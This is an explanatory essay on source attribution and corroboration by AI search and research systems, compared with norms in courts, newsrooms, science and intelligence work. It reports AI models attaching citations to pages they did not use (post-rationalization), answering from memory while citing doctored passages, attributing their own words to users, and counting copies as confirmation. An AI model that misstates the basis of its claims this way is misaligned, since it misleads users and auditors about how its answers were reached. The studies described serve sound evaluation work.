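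With news, the usual problem is a wrong or broken link. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on ten articles from each of 20 publishers. The researchers gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%.

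Across 200 prompts, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Some tools found the right article but linked to a copy on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original. Perplexity Pro did this for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*.

The test has clear limits. The researchers ran each query once, and few people use a chatbot to find out where a paragraph came from. Some publishers blocked the tools from reading their sites, so the tools could not always have found the page, but they could have said that they couldn't find it. The test also didn't examine whether a cited page supports a claim, because it involved no claims beyond the details of the article.

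Its results on links are now out of date. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep-research agents in *Cited but Not Verified*. For 12 of the models, at least 94% of the links worked, and GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks.

A link that works today may lead to a different text next month. The US Intelligence Community directive requires agencies to keep, for at least a year, a record of any source that may change or disappear, such as a web post or a phone call. AI providers could similarly save a copy of each page as it was when the system retrieved it. This would help an auditor who arrives after the page has changed.

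### Real pages that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues also checked whether citations supported the claims attached to them, and the results were much worse. They gave the agents 130 research questions. A program then split each report into claims and fetched the cited pages, and a grader model compared the claims with the pages. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% to 77%. More than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, so someone who only glanced at one would usually think the citation was fine.

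The more the models searched, the less often their citations supported their claims. For GPT-5.4, the share of citations that did so fell from 79% with at most two tool calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models drawing on many pages start to mix up which fact came from which page.

The method probably exaggerates the problem. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so an opening remark that the citation wasn't meant to support could count as a failure. If deeper searching leads to longer passages, this rule could also account for some of the decline. The grader also failed any citation it was unsure about, and the researchers checked only 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand.

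Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used a stricter format in medicine, requiring models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. They asked 14 models 222 questions based on four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and gave each model the relevant sections. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a grader model then decided whether the quotation alone supported every point of the claim. The final score is close to citation recall, but also requires the quotations to be accurate.

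The best models reached 72% to 78%. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% were fully supported. For example, it advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose but didn't mention the twelfth week.

Most of the failures were additions like this, and most of these additions were not invented. When Zhang and colleagues had a grader search the sections Claude Opus 5 had read for the missing evidence, the share of its claims with support rose to 85.1%. The model had usually read the evidence but quoted too little of it. Explicitly telling models to quote support for every point helped most of them but did not close the gap.

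Two of the researchers annotated a sample of 70 cases and agreed closely with the grader. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers wrote questions that the guidelines could answer. Real questions often have no answer in the documents, and a model may do worse on those.

Three models appear in both studies, and their order reverses.

| Model | Onweller and colleagues: citations that support the claim | Zhang and colleagues: claims with an accurate quotation that it fully supports |
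|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.9% | 79.0% |

Finding support across dozens of web pages seems to be a different skill from choosing a sufficient quotation from a few sections, so a buyer who wants to know how well a system cites should test it on the kind of work it will do.

### How often scientists misquote each other

Human authors make these mistakes too. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies that checked a total of about 32,000 claims in medical papers against the sources cited for them. They estimate that 16.9% of the claims misreported the source in some way, and that 8.0% were major errors, where the source did not support the claim at all. One paper said that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, keep their immediate memory intact, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a typical minor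 error, a paper reported 42 patients when the source said "42 abscesses in 40 patients".

About 5% of quotations were secondary, meaning that the author cited a review or another paper that was only quoting the original. Many researchers count this as an error. Readers don't find the claim in its original form, the credit goes to the wrong people, and secondary quotations have high error rates.

Error rates have not improved since the 1980s. The newer figure is lower than the 25.4% that Jergas and Baethge (2015) reported in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* because the two changed how they count. Authors often cite the same reference several times, but some studies report only the number of references. The newer analysis allows for this. The new method gives 17.0% for the older studies.

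If every wrong quotation counts as a citation that doesn't support its claim, medical authors have a citation precision of about 0.83, or 0.92 if only major errors count. Onweller and colleagues' range of 0.39 to 0.77 for leading AI models is clearly worse. The gap is hard to measure because the human studies vary widely, and human checkers of published papers are likely to be more forgiving than a grader that fails every uncertain case. None of the 46 studies counted claims that lacked a needed reference, so there is no human figure for recall.

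### Whether anyone opens the link

Most readers probably don't check the sources they are given. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes an Ipsos survey for a British publishers' association. In it, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. Respondents were only saying what they would do, and the publishers who paid for the survey lose money when people don't click. Even so, the share of claims that users check must be lower than these figures, because someone who opens one link out of ten leaves the other nine unchecked.

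A citation that nobody opens can do harm. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned that reference numbers may be only "the trappings of credibility". Columbia Journalism Review cites a BBC report that found people are more likely to trust an AI answer that names the BBC as its source, even when the answer is wrong. If so, a bad citation is worse than none, because it makes a false claim more persuasive.

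Citations can protect readers who never check them, if somebody else does. If a newspaper story has a thousand readers and one in a hundred opens the source, ten people could spot a mistake and complain. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and if that person doesn't open the link, nobody will unless the provider or an auditor checks a sample of answers. Attribution makes this checking much easier because the auditor knows which page to read.

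The other remedy is to make checking easier for the user by putting a word-for-word quotation beside the claim. A doctor then doesn't have to search the guideline for the right paragraph. Anyone who reads the quotation about aspirin can see in a few seconds that it doesn't mention the twelfth week.

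## First-hand knowledge and second-hand reports

Readers can use a citation to check a claim, but they can't necessarily learn from it how the speaker came to make it. Someone who watched the Velm burst its banks and someone who read about it at home can both cite the same newspaper, but only the first can say whether the water rose before or after the dam's gates opened. Courts, newsrooms and laboratories expect people to separate what they found out themselves from what others told them.

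### What a witness may repeat

US federal courts have the most explicit version of this norm. *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, lets a witness testify about something only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. This requirement is easy to meet, because the witness's own testimony ("I was standing on the bridge") can be that evidence. Expert witnesses are exempt and may rely on other people's work, but courts check whether their methods are reliable.

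The rule against hearsay usually prevents a witness who was not on the bridge from repeating what a friend said about it. *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), another part of the Federal Rules, defines hearsay as a statement that someone made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The committee that drafted the rules explained in its notes that people can misperceive an event, misremember it or describe it badly. Courts try to expose such errors by having witnesses swear an oath, appear in person and answer the other side's questions, but the absent friend does none of these things.

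Whether a statement is hearsay depends on what a party is trying to prove with it. The committee gives the example of a car dealer who lost his franchise. His customers' letters of complaint were not hearsay when the other side used them to show why it cancelled the franchise, because the letters could explain the decision even if the complaints were false. Similarly, the dam company's press release is good evidence that the company blames the rain, but much weaker evidence that rain caused the flood.

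The committee thought it would be foolish to exclude all hearsay, since the alternative is often no evidence at all. Rule 803 alone lists 23 exceptions, and most of them rest on some circumstance that makes a report easier to trust:

- Someone describes an event while seeing it or immediately afterwards. There is little time to make anything up.
- A patient tells a doctor what happened. Patients who want the right treatment have a strong motive to be truthful. The exception covers "a car hit me" but normally not "the driver ran a red light", which makes no difference to the treatment.
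- A business keeps a routine record, made at or near the time by someone with knowledge of the matter or from that person's information. A court can still exclude the record if its source or the way it was prepared looks untrustworthy.

Another hearsay exception has a weaker justification. It covers what people say in the excitement of a startling event, on the theory that they are too excited to make something up. Critics reply that excitement also makes people worse observers, so the exception guards against lies but not mistakes.

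These exceptions excuse the person with first-hand knowledge from coming to court, but somebody must still have that knowledge. When the person does come, courts can be less strict about earlier statements. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment in April that took effect on 1 December. Under it, a witness's earlier statement is not hearsay if it contradicts their testimony and the lawyers can question them about it. Previously, this applied only to statements made under penalty of perjury in a formal proceeding.

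### Reporters, scientists and verb endings

AP applies a similar test to anonymous sources, who must be credible and have direct knowledge of the information. An official who attended a meeting meets this test, but an aide who only heard about it does not, however honest the aide is. If a story relies on leaked documents, the reporter must also explain, as far as possible, how they were obtained.

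Scientific papers separate first-hand knowledge from second-hand reports. Scientists present their own measurements in the results section, explain in the methods section how they made them, and cite other people's findings. They label unpublished information from a colleague "personal communication". The separation helps anyone who later combines the evidence, because a result that one team measured and four others only cited might otherwise be counted five times.

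Some languages build the norm into their grammar. In Turkish, *Ahmet geldi* and *Ahmet gelmiş* both mean that Ahmet came. The first usually suggests that the speaker has direct knowledge of it, while the second indicates that the speaker heard about it or worked it out, perhaps from seeing his coat in the hall. Tuyuca, a language of the north-west Amazon, has different verb endings for what the speaker saw, sensed in another way, inferred from evidence, heard from someone or assumed. A Tuyuca speaker who uses the ending for "saw" to describe something that only a cousin saw misleads the listener, even if the event happened.

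### What counts as first-hand for a model

Nearly everything an AI system says about the world would be hearsay if a human witness said it. But a system can have first-hand knowledge of documents. When it opens the agency's report on the Velm, it has direct evidence that the report gives a death toll of 14, but only the agency's word that 14 people died. "The agency reports 14 deaths" is therefore safer to assert than "14 people died", and is only two words longer.

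A model's possible bases can be put in a rough order, starting with the firmest:

1. A tool result that the system produced, such as a gauge reading or a calculation. The exact input and output can go on record, though the gauge may be faulty or the system may have asked for the wrong one.
2. A page it opened. The system has the whole text, including the date and any qualifications.
3. A search excerpt. The search engine chose these few lines, and the correction may be in the next paragraph.
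4. A remembered fact. Nothing shows where it came from or how old it is.
5. An inference. It may be the first time anyone has made the claim, and there may be no source for a reader to open.

This order reflects how directly a reader could inspect a claim's basis, not how likely the claim is to be true. For example, a model's memory of the capital of France is more reliable than most blogs. The position of inference is the most debatable, because subtracting one figure in an official report from another is much safer than recalling the date of a flood on a minor river. Ranking an inference just below the weakest fact it uses would be more accurate, but that requires knowing which facts it used.

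### Citations added after the fact

A model can generate an answer from its training and then attach a page that supports it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the system had retrieved the document and the document helped to cause the statement. If a model generates the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany from its training and only then finds a page to cite for it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, though the reader would see the same text if it were faithful.

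When a model writes a claim from memory and then looks only for a source that agrees, it can pass over a newer figure on the same page or three other pages that contradict the claim. If the page backs the claim, a reader who only wants to confirm that Berlin is Germany's capital loses nothing. Scholars also write sentences from memory and look up the reference later, which is respectable as long as they read the source and would change the sentence if the source contradicted it.

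Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions with five Wikipedia passages each, then pasted a few words from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and asked again. The pasted words carried no information by themselves, so a model that cited passages for their meaning should have ignored them. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the doctored passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

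Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and compared each result with the model's citations when no text was pasted in. The comparison casts doubt on figures like the 55%, because an answer that already cites a passage tends to keep citing it. When the researchers pasted text into relevant passages that the model had not cited, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set that used other web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

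They also tested three search models that developers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the base model, and one did slightly worse. They would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points.

Pasting words into passages tests only indirectly where an answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model told to answer from the passages may just be following that instruction when it cites one that now contains the words. The model may also have read Ledger's name in the right article and misplaced the citation, in which case the answer did not come from memory.

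Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. A model that still gives the old value is relying on memory rather than the passages. In one example, the altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model gave the correct date, 1037, but cited two of those passages.

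Across six open models, all small by current standards, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the method could test came from memory. In the one family tested at several sizes, the larger models mostly had higher rates, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for leading commercial systems. Four of the six models cited regularly, and they attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

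These rates partly reflect reasonable rejections of absurd dates. When the false date was only two to five years off, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for one model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for another. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the planted date and added that the source seemed to be wrong, which is better than either deferring to the source or ignoring it.

Post-rationalization is hard to catch in ordinary answers because the cited page does support the claim, so any check of support will pass it. Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers did no better than chance in their own test, but the cited passage there gave a different date from the answer, so a competent checker should have caught the mismatch. The most promising detectors compared the model's confidence in its answer with and without the passages. This measured whether the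 model already had the answer rather than whether it had used the passages, and at best 45% of the flags were right.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a partial explanation from inside a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They ran it on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied pieces of its internal state from one run to the other to see which pieces switched a citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the subject of the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal state as it produced the answer mattered less than they had expected. In this model at least, choosing an answer and deciding to cite seem to be partly separate processes.

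### Asking the model how it knows

A lawyer would ask a witness how they know something. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, put a similar question to four open models. Each model was given a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and was then asked whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document before asking about the source never changed the model's report. The researchers then copied in the stored working state from another run with the same question and answer but a different document, and every report switched to match that run.

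So the models based their reports on something left over from the process of answering, rather than rereading the document and making up a plausible story. This is encouraging, but what was left over may show only that a relevant document was present. When the document said that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported using it, even though they also answered "Paris" without it. The researchers also kept only runs in which the model's initial report was the one they expected, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such reports are accurate.

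Language models get worse at remembering who said what after a delay. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models pairs of words in which either the user or the model had supplied the second word. When asked immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they correctly identified the source of about 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to attribute their own words to the user. In a long conversation, a model could make up a figure and later attribute it to the user. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a provider doesn't need to rely on that because the transcript shows who wrote what.

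### What a log can prove

A log of opened pages has the same advantage as a transcript, because software routinely records each page as it opens, regardless of the model's later account. Courts can accept business records for much the same reason. The model's own account is more like a witness's recollection.

Logs can more easily show that a claim did not come from a page than that it did. If the provider keeps the text of every page and excerpt that the system saw, and 1974 appears in none of them, the date came from memory or inference. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) uses agents' records to separate papers that only appeared in search results from papers that the agent searched for evidence, roughly the difference between an excerpt and an opened page. But even an opened page may have contributed nothing to the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that records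 of what an agent did often don't show which source supports which claim, and that systems should store those links explicitly.

An evaluator can also remove a source and see whether the answer or its citations change, as *ProvenAI* (2026) does. This takes an extra run for each source, and it can miss a source the model used if another page gives the same figure.

The form of the record also matters. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which AI auditors checked 50 claims from each of three research agents against the agents' own records. The auditors were less accurate with the records of the two rival agents, one of which had left only an unstructured working directory.

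### Labelling the flood answer

With the basis of each claim included, the answer about the Velm might read:

> The March flood on the Velm killed 14 people, according to the national emergency agency's report. A news story attributes the flood to record rainfall, repeating a press release from the company that runs the dam upstream. I recall, but have not checked, that the river's worst earlier flood was in 1974. I infer, without having consulted any forecast, that another flood of this size is unlikely next year.

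The provider's software could supply most of these labels from the log, without input from the model. It is less certain that the figure of 14 came from the report, but it can't have come from the model's training data if the flood happened after that data ended.

Labels can clutter an answer. The labelled answer has 64 words, compared with 30 in the original, and a long answer with a label on every sentence would be tiresome to read. Some evidence also suggests that readers dislike heavily sourced answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that AI search answers with more precise citations seemed less useful to people. But those answers also copied more text from their sources, so the citations may not have been the problem.

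Much of the clutter is avoidable. A system can follow AP in not repeating an attribution while the source is still obvious, and it can leave common knowledge unlabelled. It could also treat every unmarked claim as coming from a page it opened and linked, and mark only the exceptions, with a label as short as "from memory". Under that default, an unmarked date from memory would misstate its basis, so the provider should check unmarked claims against the log before the user sees them.

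## Confirmation by independent sources

The labelled flood answer shows that the claim about record rainfall came from the company that runs the dam. That is a reason to doubt the claim, but it could still be true. The next step is to look for a second source, which helps only if that source didn't also get the claim from the company.

### The two-source rule in newsrooms

The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, older guidance for its news website, generally required two independent sources for a story, with some exceptions. Editors could rely on a BBC correspondent alone, or on an AP report of a White House statement. They could also run breaking news from a single source if the story clearly named the source and said the news was unconfirmed, which the word "reportedly" did not do well enough. For a major story, staff had to seek confirmation themselves, by making calls or checking local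 media, rather than wait for it.

The BBC's *Breaking News* (2009) left the decision to a senior journalist or a specialist, such as an Africa editor who knew and trusted a news agency's correspondent in Senegal. If a story relied on one source other than a BBC correspondent, the writer had to say clearly what that source was.

The White House exception is safer than it looks, because AP is unlikely to misreport what the White House said and the story claims no more than that. The BBC was much warier when the Press Association, the British news agency, seemed to have taken a story from a local newspaper. It told editors to avoid running such a story unless they could confirm the facts or get more quotes, because publication by the BBC would make it more credible. Without that check, readers would think three news organisations had reported a story when only one had.

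Reuters tells its journalists that two or more sources are better than one, but it will publish news from a single anonymous source in exceptional cases. It requires that the information be credible and that the source be trusted and have direct knowledge of the situation. Reporters must never write "sources" when they have only one. On stories they initiate themselves, they should try to disprove the story as well as prove it, which guards against asking only people likely to agree.

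### Courts, laboratories and intelligence agencies

In England and the United States, a jury can usually convict on the word of one witness it believes. This is acceptable partly because the other side can question the witness. But the US Constitution requires two witnesses to the same act, or a confession in open court, to convict someone of treason, and Scots law requires corroboration of the essential facts of a crime. A witness who told five friends the same story before the trial still counts as one witness, and American judges normally exclude such earlier statements if they serve only to make the testimony look stronger.

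Scientists corroborate a finding by replicating it, which means another team repeats the study and collects new data. But a replication can share a flaw with the original. If two laboratories use the same faulty antibody, both may detect a protein that isn't there.

The US Intelligence Community directive on sourcing requires endnotes and strongly encourages analysts to add a summary of their sources as a whole. The summary should identify the sources that matter most to the main judgments and those that meaningfully corroborate or conflict with each other. It is a pity that the summary is optional, because a reader can't easily tell whether twelve endnotes lead to twelve informants or to one.

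### How much a second report adds

Two good witnesses to a flood will usually agree because both of them saw it, so agreement alone doesn't show that one copied the other. Two sources are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one source's report does not make the other's any more likely. In symbols, if *T* means that the claim is true and *R₁* and *R₂* are the two reports, independence requires:

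- P(*R₂* | *T*, *R₁*) = P(*R₂* | *T*)
- P(*R₂* | not *T*, *R₁*) = P(*R₂* | not *T*)

Suppose a claim has a 0.20 probability of being true before anyone reports it, or odds of 1 to 4. Each source would report it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so a report is four times as likely if the claim is true. The first report therefore multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even and raises the probability to 0.50. The effect of the second report depends on where it came from.

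| Second source | Chance of its report if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Odds multiplied by | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Always copies the first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Copies the first half the time | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

In the last row, 0.9 is the average of 1 (when the source copies) and 0.8 (when it doesn't), and 0.6 is the average of 1 and 0.2. If several sources each copy the first source half the time, it takes four of them to add more evidence than one independent source, and even a hundred sources that always copy it add none.

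A copy of a claim adds some evidence if the copier checks the claim first. If a newspaper reprints every true claim but only half of the false ones, its reprint doubles the odds that a claim is true, raising a probability of 0.50 to 0.67.

The absence of a report can also be evidence against a claim. If a second independent source looked into the matter and did not report the claim, the odds fall by a factor of four and the probability drops back to 0.20. Anyone who collects only the reports that agree will miss this evidence.

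### The witnesses who backed up Curveball

In February 2003 Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that an Iraqi defector's eyewitness account of mobile weapons plants had been "corroborated by other sources", as Prados (2007) recounts in *The Record on Curveball*. German intelligence officers had interviewed the defector, known as Curveball, and passed their reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which shared them with the CIA. The CIA never dealt with him directly.

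The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball, and three other informants supplied one report each. US officials had already labelled one of these three informants a fabricator, and another contradicted his own story after the invasion. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, but investigators later found no evidence that Iraq had any.

Almost 100 reports from one man count as one source. Even if the other three informants never had any contact with him, that alone would not make them good corroboration. An informant who would tell the same story whether or not it was true does not change the odds that it is true, and neither does a copy of an earlier report. A second source therefore has to be reliable as well as independent, and judging reliability is a separate task.

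The appearance of corroboration also made people less careful. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said a German official had warned him that Curveball might be a fabricator. He thought the warning was "no big deal" at the time because he assumed that there was plenty of other reporting. (The CIA's director and his deputy dispute his account of whom he told.)

Analysts also explained away contrary evidence. Images of one site showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile plants used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. After the invasion, Curveball looked at photographs of two captured trailers and identified parts that he said resembled those he had described. His identification couldn't confirm his story, because he was still its only source. The trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

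### A medical belief built on citations

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how one claim spread through the medical literature. The claim is that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced by the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and injures those fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed, a medical database, for English-language papers on the subject and found 242, with 675 citations backing up their statements.

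He then ranked the papers by a method similar to the one search engines use to find authoritative pages. Only four of the top ten reported experimental data that tested the claim. All four came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data.

Six other papers had data that contradicted or weakened the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to experimental data on the question, and the six critical papers received 6%. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so the bias seems to have been against the results rather than the researchers.

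Some papers cited contrary evidence as if it supported their claims. One team had found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this as confirmation. Other papers cited a guess as if it were an established fact. For example, one paper suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it to support the unqualified statement that the deposits come first.

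Review articles did much to spread the claim. About 95% of the citation chains that Greenberg traced ran through four reviews by a single research group, none of which contained new data on the claim. A reader who counted papers would have found overwhelming support, although experiments from only one laboratory supported the claim and those from three others contradicted it.

Greenberg studied a single claim in his own specialty, so his results can't show how common the pattern is. They also don't prove that the claim is false. But when he simulated a literature in which authors cited the critical results fairly, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. *Micropublications* proposes a data format in which authors cite a specific claim rather than a whole paper, which would make it easier to trace citations back to the original data.

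### Copies among the pages an AI system reads

An AI system that searches the web can make the same mistake. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. In 85 of them (33.2%), the system cited several pages that traced back to the same original. Another 32 answers ignored a conflict between sources. Every answer had passed an automatic correctness check, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed these faults. The figures cover one service, but the problem is probably common because many news stories are copied from others. Zhao and colleagues also trained a reward model to penalise false corroboration.

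Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many of the near-copies. They labelled 150 matched pairs, and the most common links were a shared news agency story (52 pairs) and a shared owner (40). Only eight pairs reproduced the same press release or statement, but the method can't detect releases that journalists rewrote.

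They also tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They made up false claims about invented people, showed four models one or more short reports from invented outlets, and asked whether the claims were true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
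|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

If the models had handled copies correctly, the first three columns would match. For the two small models, these columns differed widely, and the note made no significant difference. For the two Gemini models, the rise from one report to three copies could be due to chance, though Flash already accepted almost every claim after one report, so its figure had little room to rise.

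Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when given the note. Three copies of a report provide only as much evidence as one, so it should have gone back to accepting about 64% of the claims, but it accepted none. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was attached. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false. All four models are small or old, and newer ones may do better.

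### Planted claims

A propaganda network can put the same claim on dozens of websites at almost no cost. The tactic works best on subjects that nobody else covers. The Global Disinformation Index, which campaigns against disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. According to its report, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), each model repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude did so in 28%.

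One question concerned a claim that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry. It added that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could find no independent verification. A careful reporter would have written much the same. One of Mistral's eight answers reported no evidence for the claim, while others stated it as fact.

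GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The blocked sites almost disappeared from the results, but about as many answers agreed with the claims as before (10 and 13 out of 34). This may be because the same claims were available on sites that weren't on the list, but the sample is too small to tell whether blocking made a difference.

Chatbots did much better in a test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The questions came from 30 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while four search engines failed in 18 of 120 searches (15%). The test was easier for the search engines, which failed only if the relevant links on the first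 page offered only false information. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context.

The two tests' results probably differ so much because of how the researchers chose the questions. GDI picked subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. Chatbots seem to be good at finding an existing rebuttal but less consistent at noticing that no independent source has confirmed a claim.

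### Tracing pages to a common origin

A system or an auditor can look for several signs that two pages share a source:

- Long passages match word for word, or both pages carry the same agency credit.
- One page links back to the other, or both link to the same release.
- One story appears within hours of the other. Dates can also rule copying out, because a story can't have copied a press release that came out after it.
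- Both pages contain the same mistake. If two stories about the Velm misspell the dam engineer's name in the same way, one of them probably copied the other.

Matching text is the easiest sign for a program to check, but rewording hides it. Metales and colleagues' text detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. They then checked how many of the names, dates and numbers in the later article were new. This caught 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had developed from a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

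Even a filter that misses some copies can help a model a great deal. In a test on real articles with planted claims, phi4 accepted 67% of the false claims that arrived as reworded copies. When it saw only the earliest report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 14%, and its acceptance rate for true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

Simply requiring two separate sources worked badly. It let through 99% of the false claims from two outlets that had agreed on a lie without copying each other's text. It also blocked half of the true claims, because the researchers had assumed that half came from a single source. The BBC's exceptions address much the same problem.

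Published reports may share a source without any sign of it in the text. For example, two newspapers may each quote an anonymous official without knowing that it is the same person. Only the reporters could discover this, by comparing names they have promised to keep secret. An AI system can therefore rarely say that two sources are independent, only that it found no sign of a common source.

Suppose the system searches again for the cause of the Velm flood and finds five more stories that blame record rainfall, all using the same quotation from the dam company's press release. Adding five links would make the answer look better supported without making the claim any more likely to be true. The system should look instead for evidence the company didn't supply, such as readings from the national weather service. If it finds none, it could write: "Six news stories blame record rainfall, but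 all of them appear to rely on the dam company. I found no independent rainfall figures."

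## Describing and grading the quality of sources

If the dam company is the only source for the cause of the Velm flood, readers have to decide how far to believe it. A writer can help by describing the company, for example as "the company that runs the dam upstream and could be blamed for the flood", or by grading it, say as a C on a scale from A to F. A description gives readers facts so they can judge the source themselves, while a grade saves them that work but hides the reasons for the judgment.

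### What a description should include

Under the US Intelligence Community directive on sourcing, a source descriptor can cover the source's access, expertise, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, and possible deception. Analysts include only what bears on a particular judgment. They should also add a descriptor when the information is much older than the document that contains it, such as when a report from last week relies on a three-year-old interview.

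For secret reporting, analysts must take the source descriptor from the original report, and must flag and explain any substantial change to it. This stops them from making one informant look like two by rewording the descriptor. It doesn't help if the original reports already describe the same person differently, as happened before the Iraq war.

The directive's optional source summary statement should also cover the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. The statement matters more as the number of sources grows. For the Velm answer, it might be: "This account relies on one official report and one company's press release."

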